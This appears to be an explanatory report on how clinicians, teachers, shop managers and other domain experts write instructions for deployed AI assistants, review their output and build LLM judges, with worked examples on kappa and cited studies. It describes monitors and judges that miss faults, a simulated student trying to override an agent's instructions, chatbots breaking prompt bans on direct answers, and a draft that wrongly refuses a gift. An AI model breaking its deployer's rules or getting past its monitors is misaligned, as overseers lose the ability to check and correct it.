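# Domain experts without machine-learning training as overseers of deployed AI assistants

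## Who oversees a deployed assistant, and what the job consists of

Many organisations now use assistants built on large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce new text. Such an assistant answers questions, drafts letters or carries out small jobs for staff or customers. Someone has to oversee it, which means telling it what to do and checking what it did. The overseer is often a domain expert with no training in machine learning, such as a nurse, an accountant or a teacher who is qualified in the field where the assistant works.

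From September 2023 to March 2024, UCHealth, a large academic health system in Colorado, ran OpenAI's GPT-4 inside the electronic patient record of nine clinics (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024, *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages*). When a patient sent a message through the online portal, the software drafted a reply, and a nurse, medical assistant or doctor decided what to do with it.

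A nurse's morning there might have gone as follows; the messages and drafts are real. A patient asks about "knuckle swallow in the morning". The draft treats this as swelling, links it to rheumatoid arthritis and suggests hand exercises and a warm compress. The nurse confirms the diagnosis in the last progress note, where the draft got it, and sends the reply with small changes. The next patient has a thin yellowish liquid dripping from one nostril. The draft suggests that fluid from around the brain may be leaking and urges an appointment as soon as possible. English and colleagues thought this reply might suit a neurosurgery clinic but was irrelevant in the clinic that got the message, though a cautious colleague could perhaps defend it. The software had no information about the clinic's specialty. A third patient wants to send a holiday basket, and the draft politely declines because,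 it says, professionals cannot accept gifts. The American Medical Association's ethics code does allow them in limited circumstances.

The drafting tool is the assistant. UCHealth is the deployer, the organisation that puts the assistant to use, while OpenAI trained the model. Before each conversation, the model receives standing written instructions called the system prompt. The UCHealth team revised these several times in response to staff feedback, which included requests for shorter replies. The model also receives source documents, here the assessment and plan from the clinician's last progress note. The instructions, examples, source documents and rules that set out what the assistant should do are together called the specification.

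Other deployers arrange things differently. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) reports that at the University of California San Diego, only messages about refills, results, paperwork and general questions qualified for a draft, which usually appeared in under a minute. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports that staff at NYU Langone Health in New York, who could start from the draft or from a blank reply, chose the draft in 19.4% of the cases where they saw one. UCHealth staff used 12% of 21,323 drafts. So a good part of the job is reading or skipping drafts that nobody sends.

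The same arrangement exists outside medicine. *EvidenT* (2026) describes a one-month pilot in which 55 people in support, operations, compliance and product management asked an assistant roughly 4,000 questions. For each question, the software fetched passages from company wikis, policy manuals and product documentation, and the model wrote an answer that cited them.

### Why the job falls to domain experts

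This is partly because deployers mostly instruct a ready-made model in ordinary language. The best evidence is from a study of agents, meaning assistants that carry out several steps with software tools. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Fourteen of the 20 teams used an off-the-shelf model without further training. In the survey, 79% of the systems in use had a prompt that people wrote by hand, sometimes with a model's help, and only 9% used software to search for better prompts automatically.

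A clinician can write an assistant's instructions if they are in prose. Liaw, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Primary Care Subject Matter Experts*, argue that clinicians must write them, "using words rather than code". Their team of a family physician, a health services researcher and engineers built a tool that turns a clinic visit into a plan for changing health habits. The first prompt produced generic plans in inconsistent formats, with material unrelated to behaviour. Clinicians pointed this out, and the team needed eight to ten revisions over several weeks to fix it. This is decent evidence that clinicians notice what is wrong with a prompt, but weaker evidence that they should write it, since nobody compared their prompts with ones that engineers wrote alone.

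The other reason is that outside programming, answers can seldom be tested quickly and automatically. Code can be run against tests, but an agent's mistakes in preparing an insurance claim show up much later, as lost money or a patient's delayed approval. Teams therefore turn to people for this checking. In Pan and colleagues' study, 74% of teams reported that humans check outputs for correctness, and 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a human intervened. Stopping after a few steps gives someone a chance to check the work, but the study did not measure how well people did this.

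These percentages come from small samples: 20 interviewed teams for the 70%, 31 survey answers for the 74% and 60 for the 68%. Respondents could also select several evaluation methods, so the 74% is the share that used human checking at all, and 52% reported using a language model as a checker. The human evaluators were "domain experts, operators, or end-users", a broad category that includes nurses who check insurance authorisations, but also engineers who approve a proposed repair to a computer system and are already familiar with software.

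The sample also can't be taken to represent ordinary firms. Pan and colleagues found their respondents through a Berkeley summit, a practitioners' meetup, an online course and professional networks, and most of those who gave a role were technical. Only 86 of the 306 responses concerned systems in production or pilot use. The interviews were with engineers and technical leads, so the study lacks the nurses' own account of the checking. Pan and colleagues present the work as a record of the leading edge and warn against reading it as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

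A better guide to ordinary firms is *AI Adoption Research* (2026), a telephone survey of 3,500 UK businesses that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned in early 2025. Only 16% used AI. Among those using it to generate or process language, 71% had bought a ready-made system and 14% had built or adapted one in-house. Two thirds of AI users reported significant human input or checking, and 2% reported none. Follow-up interviews showed, however, that whoever had used the tool was usually responsible for the checking, and that only a few firms had a set procedure, typically a checklist. One very small business that used ChatGPT for blog posts made the case for domain experts when it explained that the person generating the post "would need to have knowledge of what the blog's about".

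This survey's sample left out health, education and public administration, where much of the other research was done. The answers also came from whoever was responsible for technology, who may not know how closely colleagues read the AI's output. The 16% figure is probably out of date. Executives in four countries, surveyed between November 2025 and January 2026 for *Firm Data on AI* (2026), reported AI use at an average of 69% of businesses, although differences between the two samples may explain some of the gap.

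### Five tasks

The job consists of five tasks: specifying, setting standards, reviewing outputs, monitoring the whole system, and acting on the findings. One person may do all five, or a committee may do the first two and leave the rest to whoever is handling the inbox at the time.

Specifying means deciding what the assistant should do, what it should read first and what it must leave alone. At UCHealth, one line naming the clinic's specialty might have prevented the draft about brain fluid. The task tends to grow over time. About half the prompts in the survey by Pan and colleagues had fewer than 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), but 12% exceeded 10,000, and interviewees said long prompts had built up as teams added exceptions, policies and safeguards.

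Setting standards means deciding what a good answer is before anyone grades one, which can be hard even among colleagues. Hao, Holmes and colleagues (2026), in *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications*, asked Mayo Clinic clinicians to grade replies to prostate cancer patients, some from the care team and some from a GPT-4 tool. One reply suggested AZO, a urinary painkiller. The grader thought this wasn't necessarily incorrect but would generally recommend a different drug, Flomax. The group had to decide whether to count such a reply as correct and write down the standard. Each written standard is a criterion, and a set of criteria is a rubric. A second language model, called an LLM judge, can then use the rubric to score outputs in bulk. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives experts similar duties,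 including writing model answers, naming prohibited topics and ruling on borderline outputs, and warns that their scarce time can become the bottleneck.

Reviewing is the task most people picture. One person reads one output and decides whether to send, edit or discard it. Nurses interviewed for *Value Co‐Creation Between Nurses and Generative Artificial Intelligence* described treating the text as provisional and comparing it with professional evidence, the patient's circumstances and the way their own ward works. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians in live pilots needed to edit nearly every AI draft before sending it.

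Overseeing the whole system means reviewing what the assistant does over weeks and across everyone's inbox. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed have an LLM judge rate its confidence in each response. Experts then review the low-confidence responses, along with a random sample of the high-confidence ones to check whether the high ratings are justified. Other teams keep an old model running beside its replacement because an upgrade can break a process that used to work.

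A nurse who spots an odd reply can correct it on the screen, but the assistant will draft the same reply for the next patient with a runny nose until someone changes the prompt or the source documents, or turns off drafting for that kind of message. Usually, other people within the deploying organization have the power to make those changes. Under the European Union's AI Act, the organization will also have its own legal duties when the use counts as high-risk.

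### Terms for faults and for catching them

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | The share of faulty outputs that a reviewer notices and corrects | Ten drafts contain a mistake and the nurse corrects seven: 70% |
| False alarm | A correct output that a reviewer rejects or needlessly changes | The nurse rewrites a sound reply about a refill |
| Fabrication | Content that the assistant states as fact without any basis | A draft gives a clinic phone number that exists nowhere |
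| Omission | Something the output should contain and does not | Advice on chest pain lacks any mention of emergency care |
| Automation bias | The tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over one's own judgment or contrary evidence | A doctor who would normally order a blood test skips it because the draft does not mention one |
| Drift | A change in an assistant's behaviour over time | After a model update, drafts that used to advise a visit begin to advise waiting |

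A catch rate means little without the number of false alarms, since a reviewer who rejects every draft catches every fault but saves no time. The same is true of software that flags doubtful answers. In a hospital trial covered by *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a chatbot answered patients and called in a nurse when it detected uncertainty. It flagged 34 of the 40 responses that reviewers later judged uncertain or potentially harmful, a catch rate of 85%.

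Calculating either figure requires knowing which outputs were faulty. Nobody knows this in daily work, so researchers plant known mistakes, called seeded errors, and count how many the overseers miss. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reported on one such simulation, in which 19 of 20 primary care physicians sent at least one faulty reply.

### What it takes to see a fault

Faults also differ in what a reviewer needs in order to notice them, and this matters more for oversight than how serious they are. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) gives good examples from a late-2025 test of models on 150 customer-support tasks in a simulated online shop for computer parts. The best model failed about 40% of the tasks. Stronger models have come out since, so the failure rate is dated, but the examples still illustrate how much harder some mistakes are to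 notice than others.

Anyone who knows the field can spot some faults in a single output. At the Mayo Clinic, a grader immediately noticed that the tool's advice on an itchy rash offered generic anti-itching tips without asking what kind of rash it was. Human replies have such faults too. Another grader objected to a care team member recommending ibuprofen to someone with new urinary symptoms. In the simulated shop, GPT-5 had to pick out support tickets that belonged under "returns". It missed one from a parent who wanted a refund for a purchase their son had made without permission, although the parent mentioned that the package had arrived. A support worker would have known the ticket was a return.

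Other errors can be found only by checking the source record. When asked about two graphics cards, several models searched for the brand "Vortex Labs", which the shop's database spelled as one word. The search returned nothing, and the models told the customer that the shop did not carry the cards. Even a reviewer with years of customer service experience would need to check the catalogue to see that this was wrong. The record can also show that an apparent error is correct. One of the UCHealth drafts told a patient with menopause symptoms to continue her plant-based diet, which she had never mentioned. This looks like a fabrication, but the diet was in her last progress note.

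The remaining faults show up only across many outputs or inside the system. Kimi K2 Turbo, a model given September 2025 as the current date, had to find orders from late August. It searched August 2024 and labelled the results 2025, so the answer looked right, but the search log showed the error. A reviewer who opened every order could also have spotted the wrong date, so the line between this group and the previous one is not sharp. It is clearer for patterns across many outputs. Suppose a clinic's drafts recommend an appointment slightly too often. Each recommendation is defensible from the notes, and a careful nurse approves them all. The excess appears only when someone compares a month's total with what the clinic's own staff would have advised.

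## Writing the assistant's instructions

An expert who writes a system prompt usually starts by describing how they do the job themselves, or how they would explain it to a new colleague. They try the assistant on a few inputs, add a line where an answer looks wrong, and release it. The prompt leaves out some of what they know, because experts follow some rules they have never put into words and remember exceptions only when a case calls for them. A new colleague would probably ask someone about such a gap, but a model often fills it with whatever its training makes likely, and the answer reads as smoothly as the others.

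Researchers call such a prompt underspecified. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines this as leaving out essential requirements, so that the assistant could behave in contradictory ways that all fit the prompt.

### A refund rule in one sentence

In an invented example, the returns manager of an online kitchenware shop writes one line for the customer-service assistant: "Customers can get a refund within 30 days if the item is unused." Her staff have applied this rule for years without trouble, but then three customers write in.

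| Customer | What the sentence leaves open | The manager's decision |
|---|---|---|
| A man ordered a pan on 1 March, received it on 20 March and asks for his money back on 10 April | Whether the 30 days run from the order or from delivery | They run from delivery, so he gets a refund |
| A woman's new kettle leaked the first time she filled it | Whether filling a faulty kettle counts as using it | She gets a refund, because she could not have found the fault otherwise |
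| A man wants to return an unopened toaster that his aunt gave him | Who gets the money, and whether the aunt hears about it | He gets store credit, and the shop does not contact the aunt |

The manager can settle all three in a minute. She knew the answers already, but she had no reason to write them down. Without them, the assistant might refuse the woman with the kettle and refund the next customer with the same problem. The manager's revised rule is longer:

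> Refund an item if the customer asks within 30 days of delivery and has not used it. Opening the box does not count as use. If the item is faulty, refund it within the same 30 days even if the customer has used it. If the item was a gift, apply the same rules but give store credit, and do not contact the buyer. Pass every other request to a member of staff, without promising or refusing a refund.

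The last sentence is needed because she can't list every case. A question about a kettle that fails on day 45 now goes to a person, which takes staff time but keeps the assistant from improvising an answer.

Yang and colleagues came close to measuring how much of this a model would get right without the extra lines. They collected 60 plausible requirements, 20 each for explaining code, advising travellers and writing product descriptions. They gave GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 prompts that each stated 10 of the 20 requirements for the task, then checked the outputs against both the stated and the unstated ones.

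In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, but 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply only in some circumstances. For example, a reminder about visas matters only for trips abroad. The manager's line about faulty items is also conditional. So models are worst at meeting unstated conditional requirements, which are also easy for the prompt writer to overlook.

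Putting every requirement in the prompt can make models less likely to follow each one. Models followed a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements at once, average compliance fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3, and many of the neglected requirements had no obvious conflict with the rest. People also write instructions that models often don't need. Models met 65.2% of the requirements found in real developers' prompts without being told. When Yang and colleagues used software to search for the most useful subset of requirements, the prompts became over 40% shorter and compliance rose by 3.8%.

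These models are old, and current ones can probably follow longer lists, so the exact percentages shouldn't guide prompts today. The team also assembled the prompts artificially rather than studying people writing them. Still, the results suggest that the manager should prioritise instructions about faulty kettles and gifts over requests for clear, well-organised replies. Stating a requirement also gives some protection when the model changes. Across updates, unstated requirements were almost twice as likely as stated ones to suffer a drop of more than 20%.

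### The 2023 study and what has held up

*Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023), the best-known study of the problem, dates from the time of GPT-3. It followed ten people as they tried to build a tutorial chatbot by writing instructions in ordinary language. The researchers' tool, BotDesigner, also let participants test how the chatbot handled unexpected messages. Participants tried things as they occurred to them and struggled to make steady progress. They tended to judge a prompt from a single trial and expected the model to take instruction as a person would.

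In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* interview, Qian Yang, who co-wrote the study, gave an example of that expectation. The researchers told participants that repeating an instruction such as "be succinct" would help, but participants were reluctant to do it because it felt impolite. Yang also warned against generalising from a few trials. Someone who asks ChatGPT three medical questions and gets three correct-sounding answers has learned very little about whether it can give medical advice.

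This is weak evidence about clinicians or accountants. Four of the ten participants were professional programmers and three were amateur programmers, so only three resembled the experts who oversee assistants at work. The advice to say everything three times was also meant for GPT-3. *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024) described similar misunderstandings among 16 people who used a model to get help with software. Some thought the model worked like a search engine, and some dismissed the guidelines on writing prompts as unnecessary.

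A much larger record now exists for teachers. *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 87 people working in higher education who took an online course that included prompt writing. The participants built 214 chatbots on a platform that stored every system prompt and conversation. The conversations contained over 17,000 messages between February 2025 and July 2026. A model labelled the prompts and messages, and the researchers checked a tenth of its labels by hand.

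Every prompt the teachers had actually written described what the chatbot should do, but only about 71% set any limits, mostly on accuracy or subject matter. A third (33%) told the chatbot to withhold direct answers, and under 2% mentioned confidentiality. The platform's starter template strongly influenced the prompts. Around nine in ten covered the role, context and steps, which had slots in the template, but most teachers who wrote no style instruction of their own left the template's stock line in place. Another 13% of prompts still had unfilled blanks, which rereading would have revealed.

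People using models newer than GPT-3 still judge from a few trials. The median teacher held three test conversations. For 61% of the tested chatbots, teachers did all the testing on one day, and only 14% of chatbots went through repeated rounds of testing and revision. These teachers had taken lessons in evaluating AI output, but the study took no measurements before the course, so it can't show what the lessons changed. The platform also kept no history of edits, so the study may have missed some revisions.

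The newer record gives a different picture of where those few trials fall short. Thirty-six chatbots reached students or staff. The teachers had already tried 91% of the routine kinds of use that followed, but only 6 of the 23 kinds of misuse, which included asking for the answer, having the chatbot write an assignment and trying to get around its rules. Xiao and colleagues suggest that teachers naturally play the cooperative student when they test a chatbot. Chatbots that were tested more did not have fewer failures after release, though 36 chatbots are too few to settle the question.

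One important failure was a chatbot giving the whole answer, which made up 38% of the failures with real users and 4% of those in the teachers' own tests. In 92% of these cases, the teacher's prompt already forbade direct answers. This doesn't prove the ban was useless, since a chatbot without one has no such rule to break. But the teachers mostly hadn't tested the rule. Users asked eight of the chatbots for answers, and the teachers had tried this on only two of them beforehand.

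Programmers have similar trouble. Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh and watched 14 of them work. Developers now write instruction files that their coding assistants load automatically, but teams rarely validate these files. Latif and colleagues cite an analysis of 238 such files in which over 99% departed from recommended practice at least once. Counting a single departure is a strict test, but the result suggests that learning to code doesn't by itself teach people to write good instructions for a model.

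### Eight versions of a physics agent

*Designing an AI Agent That Does Not Tutor* (Cho, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of one subject expert's attempt to write an assistant's instructions. Byungmoon Cho works at a New York community college that has two full-time physics teachers, too few to question every student in person. He built an agent on Claude 5 Sonnet to do the questioning. It asks a student to predict what happens in an everyday situation, such as standing on a moving bus, and to explain why in plain words. It then changes one thing about the situation and asks again, to test whether a student who had the correct idea still applies it.

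For this to work, the agent must never reveal whether an answer was right, as it would by saying "Nice reasoning!" after correct answers and only "Thanks." after wrong ones. Cho first listed phrases that the agent must never use, but praise increased. He thinks this happened because the list showed the model the tone it was supposed to avoid. He replaced the list with a short set of permitted openings and the principle that replies to correct and wrong answers must be indistinguishable. In eight sessions designed to draw praise, none of the agent's 16 replies contained any.

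Cho doesn't report how much praise there was before, and he changed two things at once, so the permitted openings may account for most of the change. Other research makes the effect plausible. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports that models often produce a word after being told not to mention it, though it doesn't claim this for all models. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) reports a similar rebound in the probabilities that models assign to words, but not in finished replies. It also notes that "do not mention X" is cruder than the policies that real products use. The shop manager should therefore test "do not contact the buyer" in her refund rule rather than delete it on this evidence, and she could add what the assistant ought to do instead.

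An example in the prompt caused a different problem. Cho included an example about two buses in outer space to show the model how to build a good follow-up question. The agent then kept bringing up deep space in unrelated conversations. It had copied the example's content, but he had only meant to show the structure. Cho now recommends taking examples from the same setting as the intended output and checking them as carefully as rules.

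The agent also often chose the wrong set of questions for a student, with no visible cause in the wording of its instructions. Each student entered a class number whose digits determined the correct set. The errors stopped when Cho required the agent to write its choice in a hidden note before continuing. He doesn't know why this works.

Cho found these faults by running the agent on simulated students. Between 27 September and 4 October 2026 he went through eight versions and more than 40 scripted runs. One simulated student gave a correct answer and abandoned it when questioned, one pasted in text from a chatbot, and another tried to override the agent's instructions. After each failure he looked for the cause in the prompt and revised it. He reports that he could not see the failures by reading the prompt, though they were obvious in the transcripts, and that the badly behaved students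 exposed the most failures. This fits what Xiao and colleagues saw with real users.

No real student has used the agent yet. Cho wrote both the simulated students and the scoring rules, and Claude generated the students' replies as well as the agent's. These tests can reveal a skipped question or a stray compliment, but not how often either would happen in a class. Through all eight versions, the agent sometimes asked too many follow-up questions and misquoted students, and a few behaviours came back after Cho had fixed them. Cho concludes that rules which must hold every time need to be enforced in code outside the prompt. Many domain experts would need an engineer to write that code.

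### Software that proposes the awkward cases

An expert who can't think of the difficult cases can have software suggest them. *Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for communities on Discord, a chat platform. Members write a bot's tasks in ordinary language, each with a trigger (when the bot should respond) and an action (what it should do). The system, which runs on GPT-4.1, then checks them for three weaknesses common in prompts by non-experts: ambiguous wording, overly narrow wording, and unintended consequences for the community.

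Each search works in the same way:

1. A detector picks out a phrase in the prompt that may cause trouble.
2. A generator writes a user message that should bring the trouble out.
3. The bot answers that message.
4. An evaluator checks whether the answer really shows the problem, and discards the case if it doesn't.

A selector then chooses five of the remaining cases. For the manager's original refund rule, the search for ambiguity might flag "within 30 days" and produce the case of the man with the late pan. The search for narrow wording might flag "unused" and produce the leaking kettle. The search for unintended consequences might produce the aunt who learns that her present was returned. The third step matters because a vague phrase does little harm if the bot handles it sensibly.

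To test the cases, Kuo and colleagues recruited 90 people online with experience of such communities. Each person read one of nine prompts, then judged five cases from Botender and five ordinary test cases without knowing which were which. Most said Botender's set revealed more ways to improve the prompt. Participants described the ordinary cases as obvious, or as showing the bot doing its job. The ratings of individual cases differed less. Botender's cases scored 4.1 against 3.5 for revealing improvements, and 3.9 against 3.2 for showing something people might disagree about.

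The researchers had picked the nine prompts to cover various weaknesses, and the participants were judging someone else's prompt. The participants gave opinions about the cases, but nobody measured whether a prompt revised with Botender's cases produced better answers than one revised with ordinary cases.

In the field study, 31 people used Botender for five days in six Discord communities, including groups of friends, the fans of a band and a university research lab. They made 137 proposals, put 69 tasks into use and saved 800 cases, 95% of which the software had generated. Of their edits to proposals, 59% responded to a specific case and 37% to a general issue. One participant said the cases showed that some of their descriptions weren't detailed enough. That participant's group hesitated to approve a "gaslighting bot" after seeing that its replies dismissed people's feelings.

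The study's rules inflated some of this activity. Each participant had to create or edit a proposal every day, and the software required a vote on at least one case before it saved an edit. The stakes were also low, and most tasks were jokes, greetings or links. Botender handled one message at a time and did not check for conflicts between tasks, though participants wanted it to. The study is good evidence that concrete cases help people without technical training notice gaps in their instructions. It is still unknown whether an accountant's tax assistant would give fewer wrong answers as a result.

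### Which faults experts find alone

None of these studies had experts read a prompt, then run it, and count the faults they found at each step. The division between faults found by reading and by running therefore rests on separate pieces of evidence, and it is rough.

Experts handle the routine part of writing instructions well without help. The teachers' own trials covered nearly all ordinary use, and the primary care clinicians in the previous section quickly saw that their first prompt produced generic plans. An expert who rereads a prompt should also catch an outdated policy or an unfilled blank, although the blanks the teachers left show that some people don't reread.

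Ambiguities and missing exceptions are harder for experts to spot, because they read the sentence with the answer already in mind. The manager knows that 30 days means 30 days from delivery, so she doesn't see two readings. Once she sees the case of the man with the late pan, she has the expertise to decide it. Software, a colleague from another department or a folder of old complaints could supply such cases.

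Other faults depend on how a particular model responds to the text, and knowing about physics or refunds barely helps experts predict them. Nobody would guess from Cho's prompt that a list of banned phrases would increase praise, or that two buses would turn up in other conversations. Experts would also struggle to predict that a model would miss a rule because there are 18 others, or break a ban on direct answers when a student presses for one. They have to run the assistant to find these faults, and some runs should imitate people who are careless, confused or trying to cheat. To judge more than a handful of conversations, they also need written criteria for which replies pass.

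## Turning expert judgment into tests and automated scoring

An expert can read a few dozen conversations in an afternoon, while a busy assistant may hold thousands in a week. Deployers usually deal with this in four steps. The returns manager from the previous section would go through them like this:

1. She writes model answers, meaning the replies she would want the assistant to give to real messages, such as the one about the leaking kettle.
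2. She turns what makes those replies good into criteria. One might read: "If the item is faulty and the customer asks within 30 days of delivery, the reply offers a refund."
3. She scores a sample of the assistant's actual replies, perhaps 100, against the criteria.
4. An LLM judge receives the criteria, often with the model answers, and scores the same 100. If its scores are close enough to hers, it scores everything else.

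Some deployers also use a judge as a second check during live work, but here it measures how well the assistant does overall. A criterion such as a word limit doesn't need a judge, since ordinary code can check it more reliably.

SAP, a German software company, followed most of these steps for a chatbot that answers employees' questions about matters such as payslips and leave. Afzal, Kowsik and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing and Evaluating a Retrieval Augmented QA Chatbot using LLMs*, report that SAP's HR experts compiled about 48,000 questions with reference answers from company policies. The experts also reviewed batches of 10 to 100 replies while the researchers revised the prompt. Together they chose four qualities to score from 1 to 5: readability, relevance, truthfulness and usability. One expert then scored 100 samples, and the researchers compared those scores with the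 scores of two LLM judges. Afzal and colleagues acknowledge that using one person's opinions as the standard may have biased the results.

### Twelve weeks with a chatbot team

*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest account of experts doing this work. Between June and August 2025, a researcher from Notre Dame joined a university team that was building InstructAI, a chatbot to advise university teachers on their teaching. The study draws on 70.8 hours of observation over 12 weeks, followed by interviews. The team's three members all had technical backgrounds. The domain experts were consultants at the university's teaching centre, who advise staff on problems in their classrooms.

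The team first wanted recordings of real consultations as model answers. The centre's staff explained that recording would change these conversations, which are confidential and sometimes involve a teacher in difficulty. The team then staged four consultations, but the transcripts were full of half-sentences and didn't resemble the way people type to a chatbot. So the developers built a simulator in which a model played a teacher with a problem and the expert typed the advice. Eighteen experts, paid by the hour, worked at their own pace and produced over 130 dialogues.

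An LLM judge had rated the simulated teachers' questions as good to excellent, using criteria that a developer wrote, including the breadth of the teachers' concerns. But one expert could get through only two or three conversations at a time before the problems began to repeat. Some experts also felt uneasy about giving away their professional know-how.

The team decided that 130 dialogues were too few to train a model on and used software to expand them into 1,000 synthetic ones. Nobody evaluated the synthetic dialogues directly, for lack of time. Most of the chatbot's training conversations were therefore not written by experts, and the study doesn't mention any expert reading them.

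The developers first drafted the criteria from online advice about good teaching consultations. They found the draft too generic and held three 90-minute workshops with two experts in each. The experts heard how an LLM judge works, edited the draft, compared the judge's scores with the chatbot's replies, and then tried the chatbot themselves.

The experts were supposed to assess whether the criteria would lead the judge to a sensible score, but they often drifted back to whether they liked the chatbot's advice. "It took me a minute to figure out what we were actually doing," one said. The mistake is easy to make because these consultants judge advice all day and were new to judging scoring criteria. Several wanted to see the criteria beforehand.

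They did notice replies that they would have scored differently from the judge, and they tried to fix this by clarifying the wording and adjusting the scales. But they couldn't rerun the judge during the workshop to see whether an edit had helped, and Szymanski and colleagues report that the changes stayed minor as a result. One expert asked to be able to change a few words and see how the same reply's score changed. This would probably have cleared up some of the confusion too, since an expert who sees a score change can see what the criterion is for.

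In the last step, scoring, experts had to read each conversation in full, decide which criteria applied, give a rating and justify it. They found this so tedious that the developers took it over, reasoning that the workshops had taught them how an expert would score. The developers also adjusted the judge's prompt until its rankings came closer to the manual ones, which by then came from both experts and developers. If the developers had misunderstood a criterion, the judge could have picked up the same misunderstanding, and its agreement with their rankings would have been mistaken for success.

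The developers also treated a criterion as less important if nearly every reply scored perfectly on it. This makes sense for comparing two models, which was one of their aims, but it could be a mistake for oversight. Replies that break a teacher's confidence should be very rare, so a criterion against them would show almost perfect scores and be treated as less important, even though it is needed to catch the rare failure.

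The study covered one team at one university, where the experts trusted the people running the project. It ended before deployment, so it can't show whether the criteria caught faults in real use. The project manager expected expert input to raise the quality of the scoring from about six out of ten to nine, but the study didn't measure whether it did.

### Criteria that change as people grade

Even an expert who understands the task perfectly may be unable to write all the criteria in advance. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine people use a tool called EvalGen to build automated checks for a model's output. The model had to pick out the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. EvalGen suggested criteria, collected participants' ratings of outputs as good or bad, and chose the checks that best matched those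 ratings.

Participants changed their criteria as they went, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Sometimes they wanted a new criterion for a new kind of bad output, and sometimes they reinterpreted an existing criterion. Two participants at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they accepted those in which most of the entities were proper nouns. Another participant hadn't considered whether "Nike" should count when the tweet said "#Nike", and said it's "hard to know until you see it".

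This happened with the models of 2024, and all nine participants were experienced programmers rather than domain experts. But the cause seems to lie more in people than in models, so a clinician or accountant would probably run into it too. The Mayo Clinic graders could hardly have foreseen that they would have to rule on AZO versus Flomax before the question came up in a reply.

Drift also makes the early scores unreliable. One participant twice gave a bad mark to an output that seemed fine, just to stay consistent with earlier marks. A judge that learns from such marks learns a standard the expert has already abandoned. The two participants who graded some outputs before choosing criteria found this useful, and another, who had not done this, said everyone should look at 20 examples first. The returns manager could start the same way, then recheck her first scores once the criteria stop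 changing.

She should also make the criteria specific. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), a paper on judging medical chatbots, cites a comparison in which criteria written for each question worked better than general ones. A judge has less to interpret in "the reply offers store credit and does not involve the aunt" than in "the reply handles gifts appropriately".

### Why 84% agreement can mean very little

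Before handing over the scoring, the manager has to decide whether the judge's verdicts match hers closely enough. The percentage of outputs on which they give the same verdict is a poor measure when most outputs are fine, because two reviewers who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither can recognise a fault.

Suppose she and the judge each score 100 replies, and each passes 90:

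| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert passes | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Expert fails | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The judge and the expert agreed on 84 replies, but the judge flagged only 2 of the 10 replies that she failed and wrongly flagged 8 that she passed.

Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance. If the judge had handed out its 90 passes at random, both would have passed a reply 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both would have failed it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. Chance alone would therefore produce 82% agreement. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance:

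kappa = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so this judge is nearly useless. A judge that passed every reply would agree with her on 90 of them, more than this judge's 84, but its kappa would be 0.

Kappa has its own weakness when faults are rare, because a single reply can change it a lot. If the judge had correctly flagged one more failure, catching 3 of the 10 with 7 false alarms, kappa would have doubled to 0.22. The manager needs a sample with many more than ten failures, and she should also look at the catch rate and the false alarms.

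Published agreement figures are often plain percentages. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* cites an earlier test in which five open-source judges agreed with human annotators on the safety of medical answers 68% to 99% of the time. A reader can't tell whether 99% is impressive without knowing how many answers the annotators judged unsafe.

Chance matters differently when the judge picks the better of two answers. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) had ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists choose between an answer from GPT-4o and one from the older GPT-3.5 for each of 25 questions in their own field. A GPT-4 judge chose between the same answers.

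| Who agreed with whom | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| Judge with experts | 64% | 60% |
| Judge with experts, when told to act as an expert | 68% | 64% |
| Judge with members of the public | 80% | 80% |

Tossing a coin would give 50%, so 64% is a modest result. But the experts' own agreement rate of 75% is the fairer target, because a judge can't agree with all of them when they disagree with each other. Telling the judge to act as an expert added four points.

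The last row is the most worrying for a deployer because the judge's preferences were closer to those of the people who would receive the advice than to those of the people qualified to give it. The researchers suspect this is because companies train models largely on ratings from ordinary users, but they didn't test this.

The written reasons help explain the gap. The judge tended to treat longer, more detailed answers as clearer, while psychologists worried that too much information could overwhelm a client. The judge also overlooked advice that experts considered dangerous. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told the person what they probably had based on a couple of vague symptoms. The judge, GPT-4, is now an old model, and a current one might well catch that example.

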